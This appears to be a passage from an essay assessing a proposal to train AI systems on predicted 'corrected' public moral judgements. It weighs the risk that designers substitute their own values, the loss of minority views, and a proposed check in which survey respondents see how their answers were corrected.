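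Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg trace the idea of predicting the public's corrected values to Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they were better informed. Marshall opposed the death penalty himself, which illustrates the main objection to their proposal, that designers who predict the public's corrected values may end up substituting their own. His opposition doesn't make his prediction wrong, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study that they say confirmed it.

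The risk is greatest where people disagree about what counts as an error. One designer might correct support for levelling down as confusion, while another might correct indifference to the gap between rich and poor as inattention. Each could then train a system on a different "improved" version of the same public's views. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that it may be hard to distinguish confusion from a judgement that properly depends on context.

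They reply that they only apply standards people already accept. Hardly anyone wants to judge out of ignorance, and new information would count as a correction only if the respondent also considers it relevant. This is a good answer when someone has judged a bonus in points without knowing what the points were worth. It is weaker for reversals in general, because a person who has seen both versions may keep both judgements or withdraw both, and a model that has to output one corrected answer can't represent either result.

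Prediction can also remove minority views from the data. If 70% of the people who go through the procedure settle on the larger total, the safest guess is that anyone else would too, and the views of the other 30% disappear from the corrected data. Similarly, in *Fair Like Us?*, models fine-tuned on human judgements of fair division improved by converging on the most common answer and did not reproduce the range of views. The researchers suspect that existing datasets are too small for models to do better.

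Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg mainly want to use a model to advise people such as a surgeon who has to choose a transplant recipient at three in the morning. If the model's prediction differs from her judgement, she has a reason to reconsider, and the decision remains hers. Training a system on corrected judgements protects the public less, because survey respondents never see how their answers were corrected. A developer could show a random sample of respondents the model's predicted judgement alongside their original one and ask which they stand by. If 40% reject the correction, the developer should not describe the result as what the public would think on reflection.
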